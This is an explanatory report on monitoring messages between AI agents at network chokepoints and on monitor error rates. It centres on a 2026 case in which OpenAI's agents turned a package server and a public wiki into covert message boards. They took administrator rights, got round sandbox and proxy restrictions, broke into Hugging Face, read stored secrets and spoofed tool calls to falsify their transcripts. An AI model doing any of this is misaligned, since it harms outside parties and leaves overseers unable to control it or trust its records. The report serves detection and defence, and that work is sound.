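# Monitoring the Messages AI Agents Exchange at Network Chokepoints

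## What agents send each other and where it can be read

Companies increasingly give work to groups of AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and memory so that they can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agents send each other instructions and results, and they send requests to tools such as search engines, databases and code repositories. Much of this traffic passes through a few shared points in a company's infrastructure, such as gateways, proxies and package servers. Network engineers call these chokepoints, because whoever controls one can log or block whatever crosses it.

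Companies have long monitored network chokepoints for malware and stolen data. A newer question is whether inspection at the same points can catch agents that cooperate against their operator's wishes or communicate through hidden channels, as well as malicious instructions that spread between agents. The answer depends largely on what the messages contain and who can read them.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a working definition of an agent as software that calls a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. The definition covers both commercial coding assistants and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines. On each turn of the loop, the software sends text to the model, picks an action out of the reply, has a tool carry it out, and adds the result to the text for the next turn. So a message from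 one agent must enter the second agent's model as input before it can change what that agent does.

### One job, message by message

Suppose a purchasing manager asks a planner agent to compare three packaging suppliers. The planner gives the price research to a research agent and the write-up to a writing agent.

The planner's software first sends its model the standing instructions, the manager's request and a list of the available helpers. The model's reply selects the research agent. To reach that agent, the planner can use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four kinds of object that the protocol standardises. An agent card is a public file that gives an agent's name, skills, address and login method. A message carries content in parts, which may be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. A task is the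 unit of work, with an identifier, a history and a state such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". An artifact is the task's output. The planner reads the research agent's card, sends it a message ("find current prices for these three firms") and follows the task's state until it receives an artifact.

Meanwhile the research agent needs a search tool, which it can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. An MCP tool call is short. The example in the July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains a method (call a tool), the tool's name (search), one argument (the word "otters"), and the name and version of the calling program. In the packaging job, the argument would be a supplier's name. The response may be much longer than the call, such as a whole page from the supplier's website, which nobody at the purchasing company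 wrote or checked.

The research agent's model reads that page and writes a price list, which the agent returns to the planner as an artifact. The planner copies the list into a message to the writing agent, receives a draft, and answers the manager. Even this minimal version of the job takes six calls to a model, two delegations and one tool call. One sentence on the supplier's page could pass through the tool result, the artifact and the second delegation, and reach all three models.

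MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, and A2A covers how one agent delegates to another. Both limit what each party learns. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, a tool server receives only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host, the application that runs the agent. Under A2A the other agent is opaque, so the planner gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but has no access to the research agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A monitor that reads only A2A traffic has the same restricted view as the planner. If the research agent got its price list in a way its operator would have forbidden, the artifact might not show this.

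Agents don't have to use either protocol. Two agents inside one program can pass text through the computer's memory, and agents that share a folder can leave files for each other. Even MCP traffic may never cross a network, because a tool server can run as a subprocess on the agent's own machine. That arrangement is common. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

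### Points of observation

How much an observer can read in transit depends mostly on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". According to Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), only the two endpoints of a connection can see the data in the current version. TLS does not hide the length of the data, although the endpoints can add padding to obscure it. Someone monitoring the connection between the planner and the research agent can therefore see the network addresses, times and approximate sizes of the messages, but not their text.

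The observer usually sees the destination's name as well, because TLS normally sends it unencrypted when a connection opens. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) specify an extension, standardized in March 2026, that encrypts the name. They note that the extension is not sufficient by itself, because the destination may still be revealed by an unencrypted lookup of the name's address, or by the address itself if it belongs to a single service.

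An **agent gateway** is a server between agents, or between agents and tools, that forwards, logs or blocks their requests. It can read encrypted requests because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes how the gateway handles an outgoing request. It checks that the agent's identity has permission to reach the destination, then looks the destination up in a registry of approved tools and agents, and refuses the request if no rule allows it. Optional filters then scan the content for injected instructions and leaking data.

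Gateways differ in how much they parse of the messages they forward. Google's can extract attributes such as the tool's name from MCP requests and apply rules to them. It also forwards A2A traffic, but does not parse it in this way. The gateway in Kong's *Observability and control layer for Agent-to-Agent protocol traffic* recognises A2A requests and extracts data about the task. An account on the site of the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses both protocols, describes a company whose gateway reads one argument from the body of each tool call to count how many calls concern each product.

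As of the 2026 release of MCP, the method and tool name also appear in the headers of each web request, so a gateway can act on them without parsing the body. The headers are still encrypted, so a device that cannot decrypt the connection cannot read them.

A gateway may also read a message without keeping it. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* lists log fields that include the MCP method, the tool's name and the matched destination, and the logs record whether the gateway allowed the request. An investigator could learn from them that the research agent called "search" at 10:14, but the listed fields don't include the search terms or the returned page. The content filters write separate logs. Google also offers tracing, which follows a request across several services, but recommends tracing only 1% or 0.1% of requests in busy systems. If ten suspect messages went through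 such a system and the sampling were random, the chance of having a trace of at least one would be about 10% at the 1% rate and about 1% at the 0.1% rate.

A **web proxy** relays requests from inside a company to the web, and a **cache** keeps copies of the responses so that it can serve them again. A proxy that decrypts traffic can record full addresses and page contents; otherwise it can record little more than the destination. Canale and Soulis point out that a proxy records a connection to a service but not the program that made it, so an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same model provider look identical. Laptops outside the office network may bypass the proxy.

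A **package server** distributes the software libraries that programs need. Its records show which account or machine requested which package and version and, where uploads are possible, who uploaded what. They don't include the conversation that led to the request. OpenAI's agents used a package server as a message board in 2026, although most operators would think of such a server only as a store of code.

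An **outbound firewall** decides which connections may leave the network. It gives the coarsest view, showing addresses, ports, volumes and times, but it covers every program on the network, including those that don't use an agent protocol. Traffic that stays inside the network, such as a message from the planner to a writing agent in the same data centre, never reaches it.

The **model provider's interface** may offer the fullest text. Each time an agent takes a step, its software sends the model the relevant instructions, messages from other agents and tool results, which the provider must process in readable form. The provider sees the model's request for an action and whatever the agent's software later reports about the result, but not the action itself. If the planner and the research agent use different providers, each provider has one side of the exchange. An aggregator, a company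 that resells many providers' models through a single interface, can hide from the provider which agents belong together. If a model runs on the customer's own hardware, no outside provider receives anything.

The last place to read messages is the **agent's own machine**. Software there can link a connection to the program that opened it, and can record the commands the program ran and the files it changed. It can also read text before encryption and after decryption, along with local tool traffic that no network device carries. However, somebody has to install and maintain the monitor on every machine. The Windows detector that Canale and Soulis built scans once an hour and deliberately does not read content. It caught an agent that ran intermittently in about one scan out of three, and it missed agents inside a Linux subsystem on the same computer.

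### Collusion, covert coordination and spreading injections

Operators may want to find three different things in this traffic, and each leaves its own kind of trace.

Collusion is cooperation between agents towards an end that their operator did not approve. The messages themselves may be perfectly open. For example, one sales agent might write to another: "You take the northern customers, we take the southern ones." This is a sensible division of labour if the agents work for two departments of one company, but a cartel if they work for competitors. A monitor that reads the message cannot classify it without knowing whom the agents work for and what those people allowed. Collusion can also show in the results, for instance when neither agent ever again bids for the other's customers.

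Coordination between agents is covert when it uses a hidden channel or one that nobody meant for communication. The agents may use steganography, which hides a message inside another that looks ordinary, or they may leave notes where no one looks for them. Someone reading the official messages then finds nothing wrong with them. The remaining evidence is indirect, either unusual traffic to an odd place or actions that fit together too well for the visible messages to explain. The purpose may be harmless, as when agents use a side channel to finish their assigned work sooner.

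Injection propagation starts with a prompt injection, which is text that a model receives as data but that its author wrote to be obeyed as an instruction. In the packaging job, it might be a line on a supplier's page that tells any AI reader to recommend that supplier. The injection propagates if the research agent copies or paraphrases the line in its artifact and the writing agent then follows it. No agent needs a plan of its own. Similar text appears in a chain of messages, usually starting from a source outside the system, and an investigator who kept the earlier messages can follow the chain back to the page. Collusion doesn't provide such a chain to follow, because it need not have begun with any particular piece of text.

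The categories overlap. An injection can order agents to collude, and agents can collude covertly. But a monitor for one category may be useless for another. For example, a filter that searches for injected commands will not flag the sentence about northern and southern customers.

### Reading messages and watching agents

A monitor can use three kinds of evidence: message content, metadata and behavioural signals. Content inspection judges a message by what it says. Metadata is the sender, receiver, size, time and frequency of messages, which an observer can see without reading them. Behavioural signals are evidence from agents' actions, the volume of their requests or their patterns of contact. Metadata and behavioural signals overlap, since many metadata records together make up a pattern of behaviour. For example, a record that the research agent sent the planner four kilobytes at 10:14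 is metadata. If the research agent used to contact only the planner but has begun to contact the writing agent directly, forty times an hour, that change is a behavioural signal.

Vendors already recommend watching for changes of this kind. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* suggests that operators track message rates between agents, response times, errors for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents contact each other. The operator records a baseline during normal operation and raises an alert when the measurements drift from it. AWS warns that without a baseline, operators will get too many alerts or too few. The method works without reading any messages, which makes it attractive where encryption or privacy requirements prevent reading them.

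Relying on behaviour alone has a logical limit, which Canale and Soulis set out for the related problem of telling an agent from an ordinary program. They divide what can be observed about a program into behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections, and identities, such as its publisher and the names of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both twins the same way, so if one is an agent and the other is not, it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on the other program.

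Canale and Soulis rightly call the statement trivial, but the twins are easy to build. They ran the same script once against a language model and once against an ordinary web service. Their test bench had 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and they repeated each run five times. Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checked the service at the other end, flagged no twins and detected each agent in most of its runs. The bench was small and used a single workstation. They also grant that finer behavioural features, such as the timing of a model's streamed reply, might separate real agents from real automation.

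The same reasoning applies to collusion. Two agents dividing up a market may exchange as many messages, at the same hours, as two agents dividing up a legitimate workload. Behaviour can show that a pair of agents deserves a closer look, but determining what they are doing will often require reading their messages or knowing what their operators permitted.

### Measuring a monitor

Three numbers recur in the evidence on monitors. Recall is the share of real cases that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Most monitors give each message a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random real case above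 a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

None of the three gives the figure an operator needs most, which is the share of alarms that are real. Calculating it requires knowing how rare the bad cases are. Suppose a system carries 100,000 messages, of which 10 are collusive, and its monitor has 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 5 of the collusive messages and about 1,000 of the other 99,990, so about 1 alarm in 200 is real. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it raises about 10 false alarms along with the same 5 true ones, so about a third of its alarms are real.

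| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | about 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5 | about 100 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 5 | about 10 | 33% |

In general, if p is the share of messages that are bad, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, this share depends mainly on f. In the example, perfect recall at a 1% false-positive rate would only raise the share from 0.5% to 1%. At 50% recall, f would have to fall to about 0.005% for half the alarms to be real.

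A high AUROC can conceal this problem because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare collusive messages are. An AUROC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of innocent messages score higher than a collusive one, which is about 1,000 messages in a pool with 99,990 innocent ones. Two monitors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly at the strict thresholds where an operator would have to run them, so recall at a very low false-positive rate is more informative than AUROC alone.

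The monitor raises fewer false alarms if it judges pairs of agents instead of single messages. Suppose the 100,000 messages come from 1,000 pairs that send 100 each, and all 10 collusive messages come from one pair. The weaker monitor, with its 1% false-positive rate, now raises an alarm only when a pair collects five or more flags. If its errors were independent, the colluding pair would trigger an alarm about 77% of the time, and so would three or four innocent pairs. That assumption is optimistic, because a monitor that wrongly flags one message about, say, price negotiations will probably wrongly flag the next one from the same pair, so false flags will accumulate on the same innocent agents.

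## OpenAI's package server as a message board, May to July 2026

The best-documented case of agents coordinating at a chokepoint happened inside OpenAI. From May to July 2026, agents that the company meant to keep isolated exchanged notes in readable text on one of its package servers. Hundreds of them later coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff and automatic alarms picked up signs of trouble from late May, but OpenAI did not stop the agents until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked them out.

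### How the board began

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's code can reach. Agents often need to install software there, so many sandboxes could contact an internal copy of Artifactory, a package server made by the company JFrog. Artifactory was a deliberate chokepoint between the sandboxes and public package sites. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August 2026 that it used internal package servers so that sandboxes would not contact those sites directly.

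On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It saved a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents were finding such notes, and over time they added their own. They could do this without a security flaw because the shared login OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them write files.

OpenAI trains some models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool. It believes the habit of leaving notes spread from that training to tasks where the agents had no such tool. Typically, one agent left a note in a shared system as a memory aid or a test, and another agent found it and inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as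 passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

The July traffic came from a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined this period for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

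Much of the conversation resembled a workplace chat. Wijk and colleagues classed about 37,000 messages as information or ideas and about 19,000 as questions or requests. Another 3,800 or so coordinated work, for instance by claiming a job or asking others to hold off. The board was covert in that nobody had intended the server for communication, but the agents made little effort to hide it from people. A search of the transcripts found only rare and weak examples of attempts to evade human detection, although the agents often discussed getting around automated checks.

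### The two investigations

OpenAI's report covers the whole period and all the alarms, but it is the company's account of its own failure, written while state officials were investigating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the report's key findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. The report also contains no code from the incident.

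Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The account of who saw which warning, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

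The volume of text also limited the investigation. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model had powered nearly all the rest. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

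Their data were nearly complete by the end. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for each one's author. They found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases, and a likely or certain author in 6 more. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30% of the activity.

### The warning signs in order

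In the first known sighting, around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access. The board stayed up afterwards. OpenAI does not say which team this was, how it found the messages or whom it told.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. The alert was based on behaviour, not messages, but the responders followed it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as "an improvised message board and a network pivot" (a stepping stone to other machines). OpenAI's security staff thus had an accurate description of the channel two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

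OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, but it may be that the test itself was about hacking. A port sweep that would be alarming from a payroll program may look like part of the test when it comes from an agent whose job is to break into software. The responders also seem to have missed the most serious fact, that agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory the day before the alert. OpenAI reports evidence of this only from the next inquiry, on 5 July.

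That inquiry began because the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July, and WIRED notes that the report does not explain the delay. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. It blocked the route that the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and new sandboxes no longer received the shared login.

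The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

By the afternoon of 8 July the agents had a new board, where they wrote messages as directory names instead of putting them in files. OpenAI notes that the agents who started it had been in training while the first board existed, so wiping the server had not removed whatever they had learned from using it. The main board opened that night, and within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it, not counting files. OpenAI reports no alert about any of this.

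Once the messages moved from files to directory names, a scanner that reads file contents would have found nothing in the empty directories. Servers commonly log the path of each request, which most administrators would regard as metadata. Here the path contained the message, so anyone with such a log could probably have read the conversation.

The volume was also unusual. The relevant part of the server's cache held about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of them followed the agents' message format, and most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. From a first inspection of the others, Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5% looked like normal use of a package server. Most of the rest seemed to come from agents trying to cheat. A simple comparison with an ordinary week's package requests would very likely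 have flagged that part of the server without anyone reading the names.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the company's reconstruction, in which the earliest recovered action dates from 9 July and the agents entered production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after about 17,600 actions. Its evidence was a record of what the intruders did on its own machines. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

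At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised the alert that exposed the earlier attack on Hugging Face. It flagged unusual calls to the system that manages identities and permissions, made under roles that belonged to Artifactory. By then the agents were breaking into OpenAI's research infrastructure, an intrusion OpenAI treats as separate from the Hugging Face attack. This later intrusion triggered the alert, which would not have gone off if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

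Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. That overlap and an OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's records connected the two cases. OpenAI's responders also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

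The automatic alerts at OpenAI all went off because agents were scanning network ports, had overloaded a server and caused an outage, or were collecting privileges through odd permission requests. Agents that had only exchanged messages, for instance to share test answers, would not have triggered any of them.

### Why the board stayed open

OpenAI lists the risks that its sandbox network controls addressed, including unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility into what a model does on the network. The list does not mention agents contacting each other. A note on the package server, Artifactory, never left OpenAI's network, so the outbound rules did not apply to it. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to isolate one user's activity from another's, and agents could see what others were fetching before anyone had left a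 message for them.

Many sandboxes shared a login, so the server's records could not separate one agent from another. This would have made it hard to follow AWS's advice to measure message rates for each pair of agents. Removing the login did not help, because the agents could write to the new board without one (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

The agents also had difficulty telling who had written a message, because they chose their own names on the board and anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages in total. Wijk and colleagues could work out who had written what by matching the board against the transcripts. A security team with only the server's records could not have done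 so reliably.

The third failure was organisational. One team had seen the board in May, and the responders of 27 June had described it correctly, but OpenAI says that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage. WIRED reports that OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When WIRED asked why more people had not been told, a spokesperson repeated that OpenAI could, with hindsight, have responded earlier. In its summary post, OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

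OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. This seems right but incomplete. In July the responders were dealing with a compromised server, and they repaired it. They would have seen the message board as a detail of the break-in unless someone already regarded communication between isolated agents as an incident in itself. Better detection would not have helped on 27 June, because the responders had already found the channel.

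### What the agents did to their own transcripts

The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a scoring program to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the expectation led many agents to look for ways to falsify their transcripts, and some succeeded on a small scale. They "spoofed" tool calls, so that the transcript showed a false result or even a command that had not run. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

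Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of spoofing in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases were obvious small tests. The researchers saw no agent use spoofing to hide a long series of actions, though they acknowledge that they were less likely to notice a better cover-up.

OpenAI's statement is more reassuring. The company says that agents sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile completely with the account by Wijk and colleagues, who write that the agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied to the researchers. Perhaps OpenAI's graders and monitors use other logs, or its statement concerns later changes to existing records. Neither report settles the question,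 and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's before they published.

Agents often edited or deleted log files inside their own sandboxes. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded through a separate mechanism, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent changed a transcript entry after it was recorded. Storing records outside the agents' reach protected them from deletion and later editing, but it could not prevent spoofing, in which a machine that the agent had already taken over returned a false result and the recorder stored it.

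A second record kept elsewhere can expose that kind of falsehood. If a transcript shows a harmless command while a gateway logs a large download from the same sandbox at the same moment, one of the two records is wrong. Logs at chokepoints are therefore worth keeping even where somebody already reads the agents' transcripts. Agents also left other traces of the spoofing, because they had to take visible steps to set it up and discussed it openly in their written reasoning.

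The second record offers protection only while agents cannot reach it. On 13 July agents regained administrator rights over Artifactory, the chokepoint, and by 19 July they controlled part of the infrastructure beneath it. OpenAI made its copy of the message board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the board in a way that matters, but they could not rule it out.

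### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment and changed the network around its sandboxes. High-risk sandboxes may reach only a cached internet service, and only for workflows that need it. One layer enforces these restrictions at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster, so an agent that breaks the first still faces the second. OpenAI has also added controls meant to keep a compromised machine from rewriting its own network rules. For approved connections, it lists detection of intrusions, data leaving the network (exfiltration) and unusual traffic volumes.

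Most of these measures restrict traffic leaving the network. They would have made the attack on Hugging Face much harder, but they do less to stop two agents from exchanging messages through an internal service that both can read and write to. Volume detection might catch a board as busy as July's, but it would probably have missed the handful of notes in May. Some agents in the July incident also passed files to each other through outside services, and agents elsewhere have used public websites as message boards, where an operator controls neither the server nor its logs.

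OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. This change to its incident rules addresses communication more directly. Under such a rule, the May sighting would have counted as an incident by itself.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Before July, this monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI now requires it for all training by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

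OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, the people on call then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the run went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

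OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged much of what happened. It had switched them off for these tests in order to measure the models' full abilities. The claim combines several results:

- The classifiers that screen for dangerous hacking would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe.
- A second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
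- With a product's standing instructions and surrounding software in place, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task fell to under 1% of its previous level.
- The current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

We can learn little about coordination from the first result. ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so a classifier that flags hacking would flag an agent doing its assigned task as well as one attacking Hugging Face. The third result concerns prevention and shows that these models behave much better under different instructions. The other two are directly relevant to detection, but OpenAI obtained both after the incident. It describes the tool-call result as preliminary. It had also adjusted its chain-of-thought monitors before its retrospective review to catch more of the behaviour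 seen in the incident.

Knowing what to look for makes a large difference. Wijk and colleagues' first search for deception found none of the spoofed tool calls. They searched specifically for transcript tampering only after follow-up work had turned up examples, and even that search missed some known cases.

OpenAI has not published a false-positive rate for any of these monitors, and that rate matters because of the 30-minute rule. Suppose 30,000 agents are running and a monitor has 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Once 1,200 agents have joined a message board, the monitor flags 600 of them and about 290 others, so two alarms in three are real. Three hours after the board opens, when only 53 agents have posted, it flags about 27 of them and 300 others, so one alarm in twelve is real. Responders who want to stop a board while it is small will therefore spend most of the time allowed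 by the 30-minute rule on false alarms, or pause much legitimate work.

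## Public websites that agents used to exchange messages

While some agents left notes on OpenAI's package server in May and June 2026, others used public websites for the same purpose. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers, most of whom worked for the Nightingale Collective, believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face.

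Each task gave the agents a series of timed questions, usually five, whose answers they had to look up on the web. In one task the agents believed they had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question. A break of 43 and a half minutes followed, during which they could search and run experiments but did not know the next question. An agent that had found an answer could save others the search, so the agents asked each other for answers and pooled their results. They also shared ways around the restrictions on their sandboxes. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 different names that the agents gave themselves over six weeks, though a single agent could have used several.

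### From the first edit to the abrupt stop

The earliest attempt to edit a public wiki that Von Arx and colleagues found was on 11 May, a day before the first note on the package server. Agents first succeeded in writing to DSEWiki on 24 May, and at first they posted lists of links useful for their tasks. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. This is the earliest known detection, nine days after the first write, by someone with no connection to OpenAI.

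Activity jumped on 16 June, when the agents began to address each other directly. They made about 13,000 edits over the next week. On 19 June one agent worked out the order in which the moderator was deleting pages, warned the others, and made a backup page that the moderator would reach late. The next day an agent posted a way around one of OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

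The edits stopped on 22 June, after agents had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days. Edits resumed only on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic.

### The limits of read-only access

OpenAI intended these agents to read the web without writing to it, so its proxy allowed the kind of request that a browser sends to fetch a page and refused the kinds that normally submit data, except to a few approved destinations. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* calls this the obvious control. By convention, a fetch request changes nothing on the server, but some old software, including DSEWiki's, also accepts edits sent this way. Willison, a programmer, calls the assumption behind OpenAI's rule "quite naïve".

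Replacing the old software would not fully solve the problem, because every request to read a page sends some information out. The request has to specify the page, and the address may include other information, such as the words someone types into a search engine. The server receives all of it and often logs it.

In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, Nolan (2026) reports that agents requested a single campus news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The requests contained queries meant for an FBI database of crime statistics, along with one user's access key, and all of it appeared in a publicly readable usage log. Nolan does not say whether other agents read the log, but the requests had made text public without anyone editing a page. An operator who wants agents to search the open web can limit where they go and inspect what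 they request, but cannot eliminate the outward flow of information.

OpenAI's proxy was a good place to inspect those requests. On an encrypted connection, a proxy has to decrypt a request to see what kind it is, so OpenAI's proxy could presumably also have recorded the full addresses. Such a log would have shown agents with questions about American wages repeatedly visiting a German developers' wiki, and about 1,900 edits a day in the busiest week to a site that normally received two a year. The addresses would also have looked odd because they had to contain the text of the edits.

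The number of requests alone would have been a weaker signal, because agents doing web research ordinarily make many requests. Greig reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) that the foundation, which runs Wikipedia, received millions of automated requests from OpenAI's agents but found no evidence that they had used its sites to coordinate. At DSEWiki, the mismatch between the agents' task and the site they visited was a stronger signal, and an analyst could have noticed it before 16 June, when there was still little traffic.

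The proxy and the website each had information that the other lacked. OpenAI could in principle connect a request to a particular sandbox and training run, whereas the wiki's owner saw only a network address and a name the agent had chosen. The wiki kept a history of its pages, including many that the moderator had deleted, and a list of everyone else who visited. It may also have received edits that never crossed OpenAI's proxy, since Von Arx and colleagues found agents using addresses from the anonymity network Tor and from cloud companies such as DigitalOcean. These addresses can account for only a small part of the traffic, because eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that 98.5% of suspected DSEWiki edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

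### How outsiders found the posts

After the Hugging Face attack, Von Arx and colleagues looked for other traces of AI agents on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of software might accept edits through read requests. Its suggestions included early wikis, and further questions produced the names of specific programs. The researchers then checked whether agents had used these channels.

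They attributed the posts to OpenAI because account names included "OpenAIResearcher", most of the edits came from Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and there was related traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. This evidence was not conclusive, since anyone can pick a name on a wiki and many companies rent computers from Azure. OpenAI confirmed the attribution after Reuters published the story.

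The wiki also publishes its visitors' network addresses, which Von Arx and colleagues used to try to work out when OpenAI discovered the board. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and the agents stopped the next day. On 26 June, the wiki received visits from 33 such addresses, and that day accounts for 30% of the activity that the researchers attribute to individuals at the company. They infer that OpenAI discovered the board and probably shut the agents out.

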